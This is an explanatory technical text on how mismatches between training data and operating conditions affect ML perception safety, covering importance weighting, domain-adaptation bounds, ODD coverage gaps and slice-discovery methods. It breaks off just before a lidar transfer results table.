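### Why the training data still matter

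The training data play no part in calculating the error estimate. If developers trained a detector only in Seville but tested it on a proper sample from Bergen, their estimate of its error in Bergen would be valid, though the error would probably be high.

In most projects, though, conditions missing from the training data are also missing from the test data, because both come from one collection. The detector then performs worse in those conditions, and the performance estimate doesn't reflect it.

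Training reduces the average loss over the training images, so improvements in common conditions affect it most. Suppose that the training shares match the test shares in the table. Halving the miss rate on wet nights, from 6% to 3%, would lower the average miss rate in training by 0.03 percentage points. Reducing the miss rate on dry days from 0.1% to 0.065% would lower it by about as much. In operation, the wet-night improvement would lower the average by 0.15 points and the dry-day improvement by only about 0.02. Training would therefore do little to favor the wet-night improvement, even though it would help more on the street.

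Bensalem and colleagues divide the generalisation error into parts and assign one of them, the gap between the trained network and the best network with the same architecture, to the training stage. Training can close this gap only to the extent that the best network for the training distribution is also the best for operation. A sufficiently flexible network trained on many examples of every condition might be the best for both. A small network, or one trained on few examples of rain at night, has to accept more error in some conditions to reduce it in others, and each condition's share of the training data determines where the error falls.

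### Inclusion makes it possible to correct the frequencies

If the developers know how often each input occurs in operation, they can sometimes correct for the wrong frequencies without collecting any new images. Let p(x) be the probability of an input in the test data, q(x) its probability in operation, and e(x) the probability that the detector gets it wrong. The error in operation is the sum of q(x) · e(x) over all inputs. Multiplying and dividing each term by p(x) leaves the total unchanged:

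Σ q(x) · e(x) = Σ p(x) · [q(x) / p(x)] · e(x).

The right-hand side is an average over the test distribution in which each error is multiplied by the importance weight of its input, q(x)/p(x). If an input is five times as common on the street as in the test data, an error on it counts as five errors.

The derivation divides by p(x), so one of its two requirements is that p(x) is positive wherever q(x) is positive. In other words, every kind of input that can occur in operation must also be possible in the test data, which is the inclusion condition. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) lists the names of this assumption in different fields: absolute continuity in measure theory, positivity in causal inference and support overlap in importance sampling.

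The derivation also uses the same e(x) on both sides, so the correct label for a given input must not change between testing and operation. When only the frequencies of the inputs change, statisticians call it a covariate shift. A clear picture of a pedestrian meets this requirement anywhere, but an ambiguous image may not. Suppose a dark smudge in the test images was nearly always a litter bin, while on the shuttle's route, which passes several bars, half of such smudges are people. The answer "no pedestrian" is then wrong much more often for the same image, and weighting can't correct for this.

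The shuttle's developers could weight the test data by condition, using weights of 60/85 ≈ 0.71 for dry days, 2 for dry nights, 3.75 for wet days and 5 for wet nights. With these weights, the test data give the operational rate of 0.61%. Like separate targets for each condition, this works only if wet nights in the test data resemble those on the route.

The same weights can be used in training. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) analyses the effect of multiplying each training example's contribution to the log-likelihood by a weight. The best weight for a large sample is the ratio q(x)/p(x) if no setting of the model's parameters can reproduce the true relationship. If some setting can, it is best not to weight the examples.

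Fitting a straight line to a curve shows why, because the best line depends on which part of the curve the data cover. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, simulated this with 150 training points centred at 1 and new points centred at 2. When they used the ordinary error on held-out training points to choose how strongly to weight the training points, the average error on the new points was 0.356. When they also weighted the held-out errors, it was 0.077, close to the 0.069 they could have achieved by choosing with the new points' correct answers. Unweighted validation therefore led them to the wrong model as well as a wrong estimate of its error. They also prove that weighted held-out errors are almost unbiased for any loss function, model or training method, provided that the weights are finite and known.

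### The price of weighting

Weighting makes an estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted examples can dominate it. A common rule of thumb expresses the loss as an effective sample size, the number of examples from operation that would be worth as much as the weighted ones. For n test examples it is

n / Σ (q²/p),

where the sum runs over the conditions. For the shuttle the sum is about 1.64, so the effective sample size is about 61% of n. By this rule, 10,000 test pedestrians are worth about 6,100 pedestrians drawn from operation.

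The rule is too optimistic here because it does not account for where the errors occur. Only about 100 of the 10,000 test pedestrians appear on wet nights, and the detector misses about six of them. These six misses account for nearly half of the weighted estimate, and one more or fewer would change it by 0.05 percentage points. The 10,000 test pedestrians therefore estimate the miss rate only about as precisely as 2,600 pedestrians sampled from operation would.

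The developers could get a more precise estimate from a test set that resembles operation even less. If they took 2,500 pedestrians from each condition and weighted the results by each condition's share of operation, the standard error of the estimate (the typical size of its sampling error) would be about 0.06 percentage points, compared with 0.15 for the original test set and 0.08 for 10,000 pedestrians drawn directly from operation. A test set therefore has to include every condition found in operation, but it doesn't have to match the operational shares closely as long as the developers know them.

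A similar trade-off arises when the aim is to find failures rather than estimate their rate. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) compares tests spread equally over subdomains with tests that follow operational frequencies. If all the failures lie in one subdomain, the equal spread is better when vehicles rarely enter that subdomain, while following operational frequencies is better when they enter it often.

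Predictions stop being precise well before the operational domain falls completely outside the training distribution. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods that predict an engineering quantity, such as the strength of concrete, as an interval meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. One of them uses importance weights and declines to answer when too little of its weighted data is relevant. When the new cases were mostly or entirely outside the range of the training data, this method declined on 85% of them on average. It declined just as often when given the exact weights, which it normally has to estimate, because there were hardly any relevant examples to weight.

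### What happens when a condition is missing

Now suppose 1% of the pedestrians in operation appear in snow and the data contain no snow. The other 99% keep the proportions in the table, so they contribute 0.99 × 0.61%, or about 0.60 percentage points, to the overall miss rate. The detector might find everyone in the snow or no one, so the overall miss rate can lie anywhere from 0.60% to 1.60%. No amount of data from the other four conditions would narrow that range.

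If the target were 1%, the detector would meet it as long as it missed fewer than about 40% of pedestrians in snow. That may well be true, but the developers have no test result to support it. The average also covers the whole year, while the snow probably falls on only a few days. On those days, the miss rate for everyone on the street could be anything from 0 to 100%.

*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) states the problem more formally. Some bounds contain a term for how much the correct labels differ between training and operation, averaged over the operational inputs. If some of those inputs have zero probability in training, their training labels can be anything without changing the training distribution. The term then has no definite value, so developers cannot estimate it however many images they collect from that distribution.

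### Closeness limits the damage without identifying it

Developers who don't know the operational frequencies can't calculate weights. They might still believe that the two distributions differ only a little, and this is enough for a bound. The difference between the two error rates is

R_op(f) − R_test(f) = Σ [q(x) − p(x)] · e(x).

Since e(x) is never below 0 or above 1, the worst case is a detector that fails on every input that is more common in operation and succeeds on all the others. The sum then equals the total amount by which those inputs gain probability. This amount is the total variation distance, which one can also write as

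TV = ½ Σ |q(x) − p(x)|.

The same argument works with the distributions swapped, so for any loss between 0 and 1 the two expected errors differ by at most the total variation distance (TV). For the shuttle, the shares of dry nights, wet days and wet nights are 10, 11 and 4 percentage points higher in operation than in training, which gives a distance of 0.25. The operational miss rate is therefore at most the training rate of 0.235% plus 25 percentage points, or about 25%. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful, since the actual rate is 0.61%.

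The bound is loose because it allows for a detector that always fails in the conditions that became more common. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 1%, the developers would have to show that the distance is below 0.00765, which means that those conditions gained less than 0.8 percentage points of share in total. One wet month could exceed that. A lower target would require the distributions to be even closer.

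Testing each condition separately tightens the bound considerably. If the developers know that the miss rate is between 0.1% and 6% in every condition, the two error rates can differ by at most the total variation distance times the width of that range, which is 0.25 × 5.9 points, or about 1.5 points. The bound falls from 25% to 1.7%. Even if they don't know how often each condition occurs in operation, the operational miss rate can't exceed 6% as long as no other conditions occur. This is the mathematical reason for setting separate targets in the stop-sign example.

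An operational domain can be close to the training distribution without lying inside it. For example, adding the 1% of snow raises the total variation distance only from 0.25 to 0.256. A condition absent from the data can't make up a larger share of operation than this distance, so a small distance limits how much the gap can matter on average. Inclusion gives no such limit, because two cities could have the same four conditions and still be at a distance close to 1 if one were nearly always dry and the other nearly always wet.

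At the sensor level, total variation distance is often too strict because it counts every difference between the images, including those that do not affect the detector. If the shuttle gets a new camera that gives every image a faint green tint, a simple program could always tell the old images from the new ones. The distance is then 1 and the bound allows a miss rate of 100%, even though the detector may ignore the tint completely.

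### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) developed a measure of distance between domains in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It counts only differences that a given kind of model could respond to. They consider classifiers that answer yes or no, such as one the shuttle could use to decide whether a patch of an image shows a pedestrian. Developers train the classifier on data from a source domain, here the data they collected, and then use it in a target domain, here the shuttle's operation.

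Ben-David and colleagues' opening theorem uses a divergence equal to twice the total variation distance, so its bound is even looser than the one above. They reject that measure for practical use because developers can't estimate it accurately from finite samples without knowing more about the distributions, and because it includes differences that are irrelevant to the classifier.

Ben-David and colleagues replace it with the HΔH-divergence, written d_HΔH. Here H is the set of all classifiers that the developers might have trained, such as every network with a certain architecture. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some inputs, and how often they disagree may differ between the source domain and the target domain. The divergence is twice the largest such difference over all pairs in H. If no two networks in H disagree because of the green tint, the tint adds nothing to the divergence.

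With ε_S(h) for a classifier's error in the source domain and ε_T(h) for its error in the target domain, the bound is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH + λ.

The last term is the joint error. It is the lowest total of source error and target error that any single classifier in H can achieve:

λ = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*),

where h* is the classifier that achieves it. The proof compares the trained classifier h with h* and takes only a few steps:

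1. In the target domain, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. So ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement there.
2. By the definition of the divergence, they disagree in the target domain at most ½ d_HΔH more often than in the source domain.
3. In the source domain they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so at most at a rate of ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

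Adding these up gives the bound. Developers can measure ε_S(h) with labelled images from their own collection. They can estimate the divergence from unlabelled images of both domains, in principle by training a classifier to tell the domains apart. So for these two terms, they could collect street images from a shuttle with a human driver and wouldn't need to label them.

The joint error is different because it includes ε_T(h*), an error in operation that nobody can calculate without correct labels from operation. Suppose the labellers of the training data counted a person pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian, while the safety requirement treats them as a cyclist. If 2% of the patches in both domains show such people, every classifier is wrong about them in one domain or the other, so λ is at least 0.02 even if the unlabelled images are identical in both domains and the divergence is zero.

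If the developers did obtain enough labels from operation to check λ, they could use them to measure the detector's error there, and would no longer need the bound for their safety argument. Ben-David and colleagues expect λ to be small in the cases where adapting a classifier makes sense, and they describe the bound as relative to the joint error. A developer who writes in a safety case that λ is small is replacing the assumption that the bound was supposed to support with another assumption about operation.

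A more flexible network does not solve the problem either. It tends to reduce λ, because some setting of its parameters will probably do well in both domains. But it also allows more pairs of networks whose outputs can differ depending on irrelevant details such as the tint, which raises the divergence towards the total variation distance.

Estimating the divergence from samples also adds a term for sampling error. This term grows with the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that the classifiers in H can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of one million and a million unlabelled images from each domain, the term is about 21. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, the bound is then uninformative. For a modern perception system, the bound is useful mainly for identifying which quantities matter.

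When the two domains don't overlap, the error bound provides no guarantee, even with unlimited data. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) notes that a classifier can then separate the domains perfectly, so half the divergence reaches its maximum of 1 and the bound exceeds 100%. The paper concludes that overlap is necessary for successful transfer, but the mathematics doesn't establish this, because transfer may still succeed without a guarantee. In its argument, the paper makes the more careful claim that a classifier cannot be expected to handle arbitrarily novel inputs "without additional knowledge".

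### Rare conditions, missing conditions and extrapolation

Inclusion is a weak property, because any positive probability satisfies it. All four conditions in the shuttle's table are in the data, yet the detector misses 6% of pedestrians on wet nights, perhaps because the training data contained so few of them. Inclusion also describes the distribution, not the images the developers have. If one image in 100,000 shows a pedestrian with an umbrella in fog, the training distribution includes that case, but a collection of 50,000 independent images has about a 61% chance of containing no examples of it.

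A network can sometimes perform well outside its training distribution. A pedestrian in snow still has a head, legs and a familiar way of walking, and a network that relies on these may find people in weather it has never seen. Experiments are needed to show how often perception systems manage this. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) describes work showing that, when inputs consist of very many numbers, most new ones lie outside the convex hull of the training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of training examples. In this sense, most new images require extrapolation even when they come from the training distribution. This doesn't invalidate a test score, because a random test set contains such images in the same proportion as operation does. The score stops being informative when operation produces images from a region that the test distribution doesn't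 cover.

To predict the error in such a region, developers must assume something about how it relates to the known region. In Shimodaira's result, the assumption is that the model has the right form. An unweighted fit to data from one region then gives the right answer elsewhere too, just as two exact points determine a straight line. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that models can extrapolate well beyond their training data when the true relationship is holomorphic, a very strong kind of smoothness in which behaviour in one region determines behaviour everywhere else. Its theoretical methods also need an advance estimate of the region where the new inputs will lie.

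Nobody has shown that the mapping from pixels to pedestrian labels is smooth in this way, and there are reasons to doubt it. For example, a small change in an image can reveal a face behind a parked van, which changes the correct answer from "no pedestrian" to "pedestrian".

Developers can't use the training data to decide which premise to adopt, because models that agree inside the data may behave quite differently outside it. Lawal and colleagues found that models built from decision trees produce intervals that stop changing beyond the training range, because a tree gives the same answer for every value past its last branch. In another family of models, choosing a smoothness formula based on the training data raised or lowered the share of new cases inside the intervals by up to 47 percentage points. Across all the methods, improvements on held-out training data had almost no correlation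 (0.04) with improvements on new cases under the severe shift.

An extrapolation premise therefore needs support from another source. That support might come from physics, such as a calculation of how falling snow reduces contrast, together with evidence that the detector's performance depends only on contrast. More often it will come from a test. The shuttle's developers could leave snow out of the training data and still collect a few hundred labelled pedestrians in snow for testing. With 400 independent examples from snowy days like those on the route, the uncertainty about the overall miss rate would shrink from one percentage point to about a tenth of a point.

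## Can data cover every listed condition and still miss the operational domain?

Anyone who compares the shuttle's images with a list of conditions will notice that none show snow. But even if the developers have 10,000 labelled pedestrians for each of the four conditions in the ODD, from dry days to wet nights, the images can still differ from what the camera records in service. This is because the list's description of the street doesn't determine the pixels, which are the detector's only input.

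Abrecht and colleagues name fourteen "safety concerns", or sources of weakness in a perception network. Four of them explain how data can match a written ODD and still differ from what the vehicle encounters on the road. People can specify an ODD only in limited detail, a finite dataset covers only part of it, the world changes after the data is recorded, and the data may come from different equipment or processing than the vehicle's.

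### What a completed list leaves open

How much detail a description needs depends on who will use it. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of an intersection. For planning a manoeuvre, the description needs only the lanes, signs, traffic lights and road users. For a camera, it also needs the light, the weather, and the colour and texture of everything in view, and at the level of single pixels the possibilities are practically infinite. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (2022) draws the input space as a plane. The ODD is an interval along one axis, which stands for properties that people can name. Each input also has a position along the other axis, which nobody can specify and which varies at random.

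Some of that variation affects safety. Suppose, with invented figures, that on wet nights the detector misses 2% of pedestrians through a clean windscreen and 22% when headlights cause glare on a smeared one. If the recording crew wipes the glass every morning, glare might appear in 5% of its wet-night images, which gives a miss rate of 3%. If a shuttle in daily service has glare 30% of the time on wet nights, the detector misses 8%. Even if the developers set a separate target for wet nights and met it, the miss rate on the street is nearly three times the one they measured. They can add glare to the list, but the same problem could then arise with faded lane markings, reflective clothing or a property that nobody has thought of. Recording on real streets captures such details only about as often as they occur on the crew's routes.

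Coverage can be insufficient even for properties that everyone can name, because there are so many rare cases. Abrecht and colleagues warn about heavy tails, where the probability of unusual events falls so slowly that together they remain a noticeable share of operation. If there are 1,000 different situations, each as rare as the earlier pedestrian with an umbrella in fog, at one image in 100,000, together they make up 1% of operation. A collection of 50,000 independent images would miss about 607 of them, and one twice as large would still miss about 368. To miss only 10, the developers would need about 460,000 images, which would still include only four or five examples of a typical situation.

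Many of these situations are combinations of familiar things. A list may contain "pedestrian" and "bicycle" without distinguishing someone who rides a bicycle from someone who pushes one. Wiesbrock argues that ODDs are too complex for tree-like lists and favours formal descriptions that also record how things are related. Such a description can include the relation "pushes", which helps developers notice the second case. It also multiplies the number of cases they have to cover, and Wiesbrock accepts that nobody can enumerate every driving situation.

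The ODD's list of conditions can also miss changes over time, because the street or the sensor can change while the wording still applies. For example, "pedestrians in dry weather by day" applied to city streets before electric scooters arrived and still applies now.

The last of the four concerns, domain mismatch, comes from the developers' own choices about cameras, image processing and synthetic data, and a list of operating conditions can fail to reveal it. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained it on synthetic images from Google Earth Studio and left the real footage out of their tests to avoid having to adapt the model to it. A synthetic view from the right distance and angle meets the geometric conditions of their ODD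 as well as a cockpit photograph does, so meeting those conditions doesn't show whether the network works on real video.

Using several cameras can be useful. Abrecht and colleagues note that varied equipment in the training data can make a network more robust, and that varied equipment in the test data can serve as a robustness test. But treating the resulting score as an estimate for the vehicle's own camera is an error, and it goes unnoticed until someone examines how the network behaves on data from the target domain.

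### A take-off envelope with three gaps

The missing property is hard to identify in a camera image. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) use an example with only two numbers, altitude and speed. A flight envelope specifies the combinations of altitude and speed at which an aircraft must work properly. Speed is given as a Mach number, the ratio of the aircraft's true airspeed to the local speed of sound.

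In the example, a learned component handles a function during take-off. As in EASA's guidance, the constituent consists of the model and the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. The constituent and the model each have an ODD, and operation needs a third set of limits.

| Domain | Mach number | Altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Constituent, as specified | 0 to 0.4 | −1,300 to 15,000 ft |
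| Constituent, as operated | 0 to 0.5 | −1,300 to 15,000 ft |
| Model | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 15,000 ft |

These are outer limits, and some combinations within them don't belong to the domain. For example, no aircraft begins its take-off at Mach 0 and 15,000 ft, because no runway is that high.

The upper speed limit is too low for heavy aircraft, such as cargo aircraft, which often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off and may reach 0.5. The limit is a legitimate restriction if the developers meant to exclude cargo aircraft. Otherwise, a requirement is missing, and they may discover this only in service. Their dataset could contain every combination of speed and altitude in the specified domain and still have no example of a take-off at Mach 0.45. In terms of the four-premise argument, the data would cover an ODD that doesn't cover operation.

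The developers know about the gap below sea level. They have too little take-off data from there to train on, so they restrict the model to altitudes of 0 ft and above, although the constituent has to work down to −1,300 ft. An input at Mach 0.4 and −1,300 ft, for instance, is valid for the constituent but not for the model, so the surrounding software has to pass it to another function instead of the model. This gap is fairly harmless as long as somebody builds and tests that function.

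The remaining gap comes from air temperature, which appears in neither range. The developers described the domain only by altitude and speed, and either ignored temperature or assumed it would be the same as when they collected the data. Sound travels faster in warmer air, so an aircraft at the same true airspeed has a lower Mach number. The model then receives an ordinary value that is wrong for the situation. Kaakai and colleagues mark a point at Mach 0.3 and 14,000 ft to which the model responds as if the aircraft were flying at Mach 0.225. The size of that difference is only illustrative, since warming from −10 °C to 20 °C would lower Mach 0.30 to about 0.284, and no weather could lower it to 0.225.

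They call such data "novelty". A data point is a novelty if it lies inside the ODD as the developers described it but would lie outside if that description included at least one more parameter. The word is a little misleading, because a novelty can have the same recorded values, such as altitude and Mach number, as a training example.

Glare on the shuttle's windscreen would be a novelty if the developers would have excluded strong glare from the ODD had they thought of it, and the remedy would be to limit operation. If they would have kept it in the ODD, the glare would be a coverage gap, and the remedy would be to collect data on it.

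Faulty processing can also make data from outside the domain appear to be inside it. In another of the paper's examples, a scaling error turns an altitude of 20,000 ft, far outside the take-off domain, into 2,000 ft. The model then returns a confident-looking value for an ordinary take-off.

A simple check of speed and altitude would detect the cargo aircraft and the airfield below sea level, but not the warm air or the scaling error. Kaakai and colleagues say that monitoring in operation may not detect novelty at all, because developers who could detect it would already have made the relevant feature an ODD parameter. This seems too pessimistic for their example. Aircraft routinely measure air temperature, so an instrument on board could already be recording a quantity that the developers overlooked. But somebody still has to realise that the quantity matters, which is why Kaakai and colleagues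 put the most emphasis on identifying parameters thoroughly during development.

### "In the ODD" and "in distribution"

The ODD sets conditions and the training distribution gives probabilities, so whether an input falls within the ODD does not determine how probable it is under the training distribution. The shuttle could encounter both probable and improbable inputs inside the ODD, and both kinds outside it.

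| | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| **In distribution** | A person in an ordinary coat crosses a city street on a dry day | A person stands beside a motorway, a scene common in a purchased dataset that the developers added to their training images |
| **Out of distribution** | A carnival troupe in full-body costumes crosses the same street on a dry day | A person walks through a snowstorm, and no training image shows snow |

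Dario and colleagues found the same situation as in the motorway scene when they examined LARD, a public dataset for detecting runways during landing. Their ODD requires the aircraft to be inside a cone in front of the runway, with limits on distance, path and attitude. Only 7,868 of LARD's 12,212 synthetic training images (about 64%) met those limits. A network trained on the whole set would have learned from thousands of images outside the ODD. Dario and colleagues removed those images before training. They could check only position and attitude, because the dataset has no information about weather.

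They also made blurred and noisy copies of the test images. Each copy kept the aircraft's recorded position and attitude, so copies of images from inside the cone still passed every check against the ODD, although many no longer resembled the training images.

They nevertheless draw the training distribution wholly inside the ODD because, they say, developers usually collect data to represent an ODD they have already written. They acknowledge that in theory neither region has to contain the other. The diagrams are reasonable as a goal, but a reviewer who took them as a description of real datasets would overlook cases like LARD's.

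Neither property determines whether the network's answer is correct. Dario and colleagues call the set of inputs that a model handles correctly its "model scope". A detector may find people in carnival costumes and miss a person in an ordinary coat. Model scope also differs between two models trained on the same data, and nobody can know a model's scope completely, because that would require the correct answer for every possible input.

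### The case for interrogating the model

In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (2024), Ryan and McDermid argue that safety engineers give written domains too much weight. They explain that such domains work for conventional machinery because engineers can design a part for a certain temperature range, and a simple sensor can detect when the temperature leaves it. A human operator also understands the environment much as the designers do and can react when it changes. Neither condition holds for a neural network, which processes arrays of numbers and has no understanding of context.

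In one of their examples, a widely used detector called YOLOv5 labelled a painting on the wall of a building as a bus. The scene could easily meet every listed condition for city driving, and no ODD would list that particular painting. They also cite the 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated test car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The car's software kept changing its classification of her and lost track of her path. They argue that more detailed ODDs, more edge cases and more data will "at best" fill a few more gaps. The growing number of completed checks may also give developers more confidence than the system deserves.

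Abrecht and colleagues point out that two networks can perform equally well on the training measure and still have completely different, non-obvious weaknesses. A domain description written before training is the same for both networks, so it can't show where either one fails. The conditions that people find difficult may also be the wrong ones to worry about. In Dario and colleagues' tests, the share of images with a detection error was about 20% without corruption, 29% with the strongest fog and 82% with the strongest sensor noise. Most people writing an ODD would list fog, but fewer would think of sensor noise. The comparison is rough because the severity levels of fog and noise have no common scale.

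Ryan and McDermid would still use a human description to design the component. After training, they would investigate the model to find the domain where it actually works, describe the gaps, and look for protection elsewhere in the system. They would retrain only if a gap was dangerous and they had no better way to deal with it.

Written domains have two advantages that such an investigation can't easily replace, and the first is traceability. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) describes a team that built the ODD of a drone detector from scenarios supplied by domain experts. The scenarios specify objects, such as drones and birds, and attributes, such as the type of drone or the position of the sun. The team then refined the ODD from the whole system down to the learned part. A reviewer can trace a requirement for images with a low sun back to a scenario that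 an expert considered realistic. A list of inputs on which one version of a network fails has no such link to the system's purpose.

The other advantage of a written limit is that people can enforce it. An operator can keep a shuttle in the depot when snow is forecast, and an authority can check that it did, but nobody could write an operating licence based on unusual activity inside the network. Dario and colleagues also note that engineers can verify and certify monitors that check explicit rules.

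*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) derives the boundary of the ODD from data. The method produces a fixed region, so every point is either inside or outside it, and the order of the data doesn't affect the result. The paper rejects using a neural network to draw the boundary because the network would need its own training, assurance and ODD. But the boundary shows where the developers have examples, and the model may still fail inside it.

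Ryan and McDermid acknowledge difficulties with their proposal and are unsure how feasible it is. Someone has to translate what the model has learned into terms safety engineers can use. Each round of retraining may also change the domain in which the model works, and therefore the safety measures that depend on it. Their short paper contains no experiment. It makes a good case that a completed list is weak evidence about a network, but whether investigating the network gives better evidence depends on methods that other researchers have supplied.

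### Searching for weak slices

The closest thing to such a method is slice discovery, which searches the test data for slices on which the network makes far more errors than average. A slice is a subset of the data whose members share some property, such as pedestrians in dark clothing who are partly hidden. The algorithm can't just group all the errors together, because that wouldn't show what caused them.

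*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding where vision models fail, using properties of the kind found in an ODD. Few datasets record whether each pedestrian wears dark clothes, so the method uses CLIP, a model trained on images and text together, to add such labels. It crops each pedestrian from the image, uses CLIP to match the crop to a description such as "dark" or "bright" clothing, and records whether the network under test detected the person. Another algorithm, SliceLine, then ranks slices of the data, each defined by one or two properties, by error rate and size.

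CLIP's mistakes can hide a weakness. Suppose a detector misses 40% of people in ponchos and 4% of everyone else, and only half of those whom CLIP labels as wearing ponchos really are. The measured miss rate for the "poncho" slice is then

0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 4% = 22%.

If the developers know how often CLIP is right, they can correct the error rates calculated from its labels. Gannamaneni and colleagues estimate how often it is right by checking 60 images for each label. They tested the correction on photographs of celebrities that people had already labelled with the true properties. The network under test was supposed to recognise a person in each picture, but it often answered "artifact" when the person wore a hat. For women in hats, its true error rate was 69%. The CLIP labels alone gave an estimate of 38%, and the correction raised it to 61%. The correction assumes that CLIP's mistakes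 are unrelated to the network's, but the experiments showed that this isn't always true.

They then examined three published networks, each on the dataset it was trained for. Two of the datasets show roads and the third, RailSem19, shows railway scenes. The table gives the worst of the five top-ranked slices for each network. The overall error rates are calculated from the published differences.

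| Network and dataset | Share of pedestrians in the slice | Error in the slice | Error overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100k | 14% | 22% | 5.7% |
| SETR, Cityscapes | 9% | 10% | 1.5% |
| Panoptic FCN, RailSem19 | 8% | 100% | 54% |

For the two road networks, the weak slices often involved people who were partly hidden, or a particular skin colour or clothing colour. For the railway network, age was the important property. A dataset with plenty of "pedestrians" would therefore have met a requirement to cover them, even though the road networks missed some kinds of pedestrian four to seven times as often as they missed pedestrians on average. These errors occurred on data from the same collections as the training images, so even a perfect match between training and operation wouldn't have prevented them.

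The railway figures are uncertain. The 100% is a corrected estimate, not a direct count, and the published results for another slice of the same data imply an overall error of 64% instead of 54%. The labels also vary in quality. CLIP recognised only an estimated 23% of the brightly dressed people in Cityscapes. An earlier paper from the same group, *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* (2023), warns that relying on CLIP adds another black box that somebody has to validate. A weak slice also doesn't establish a cause, since dark clothes might be more common in dark scenes.

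The method does only part of what Ryan and McDermid asked for. It examines the trained network, and its results are easy to act on because developers know what kind of pedestrian to photograph next. But it can find weaknesses only along properties that people chose in advance, and it looks only for missed pedestrians. The painting that YOLOv5 misidentified as a bus was a false detection. To search for false detections in the same way, developers would have to describe most of the other things that can appear in a street.

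Other methods don't need a list. Spotlight groups images that look similar in the final layers of the network under test, which is closer to the interrogation that Ryan and McDermid had in mind. DOMINO groups images by their CLIP representations and then generates a description of each group. Gannamaneni and colleagues ran both on the celebrity photographs. Spotlight found a group with a 92% error rate, but it doesn't provide descriptions, and they couldn't easily tell from the pictures what the group had in common. DOMINO's top group contained 64% of all the missed people, but they judged its descriptions too generic to be useful. Ryan and McDermid foresaw this translation problem. The comparison somewhat favours the list-based method, because it partly measures how well each group overlaps with slices built from the listed properties.

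All these methods search only the images the developers already have. If the shuttle's test set contains no one in a carnival costume, no slice will reveal that the detector misses such people. Some slices will also contain too few images to support a conclusion. If a detector finds all 12 people in a slice, its true miss rate could still be as high as 22% at 95% confidence. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) therefore proposes a protocol that starts from safety concerns, turns them into slices, and directs a limited testing budget towards those slices. If a slice has too little evidence, the developers have to report this instead of treating the slice as covered.

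## How much does perception degrade when training and operation differ?

To measure how much a mismatch degrades perception, researchers test a trained network on data that differ from its training data in a known way, such as data from a different country, in fog or from another laser scanner. The result depends heavily on the comparison they use. Suppose the shuttle's detector finds 99% of pedestrians in Seville and 90% in Bergen. Some of that nine-point drop may be because Bergen's streets are harder. If a detector trained in Bergen finds only 92% there, the mismatch accounts for two of the nine points. The more informative experiments therefore include a second network trained on the target data, but many studies report only the drop.

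### Weather and sensor noise

Fog and noise are the easiest differences to study because a program can add them to thousands of stored images without changing the labels. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) separates such changes from semantic shifts, where the objects themselves look or behave differently. Its examples are an overturned truck and, for a pedestrian detector trained in summer, people in winter clothes. Such cases are scarcer in benchmarks because somebody has to find and photograph them.

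*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) applied artificial snow, fog, blur and noise to standard datasets, including the Cityscapes street scenes. Common detectors kept only 30% to 60% of their original performance. Training on images redrawn in the style of paintings recovered a substantial part of the loss, even though these images don't resemble fog. Results were also mixed in the 2026 runway tests described earlier, where the strongest sensor noise reduced performance far more than the strongest fog did.

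A small measured drop in performance can also be misleading. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested 12 vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. They asked the models about driving scenes with clean images, corrupted images and no image. The models often gave plausible answers when the image was badly degraded or missing, because they could guess from the wording of the question and general knowledge about traffic. Comparing only the clean and corrupted scores could have made the models look robust to bad weather, when some of their answers didn't depend on the image.

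### Training in Germany and testing in the United States

The best-known experiment on changing location between training and testing used lidar, a laser scanner that measures the distance to surrounding surfaces as a cloud of points. *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) trained the same type of car detector, PointRCNN, separately on each of five public driving datasets, then tested every detector on all five.

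KITTI comes from the area around Karlsruhe in Germany and Lyft's dataset from Palo Alto, both in clear weather and daylight. Waymo's dataset comes from Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco, Argoverse from Miami and Pittsburgh, and nuScenes from Boston and Singapore. The scanners also differ. KITTI's car had one scanner with 64 laser beams, the nuScenes car had one with 32, and Waymo's car had five scanners.

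The scores are average precision, as in the stop-sign example, but for cars only and on a scale from 0 to 100. A detection counts only if the predicted box and the true box overlap by more than 70%, where overlap is the volume they share divided by the volume they cover together. This threshold is strict in three dimensions, because a box in the right place but 12% too small in length, width and height has an overlap of only 0.88³, or 68%, and counts as a miss. Seen from above, where height doesn't matter, the same box has an overlap of 77% and counts as a hit.

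The table gives results for the easiest cases, fully visible cars within 30 metres. Each cell shows the score of the transferred detector, then the score of a detector trained on the target dataset.

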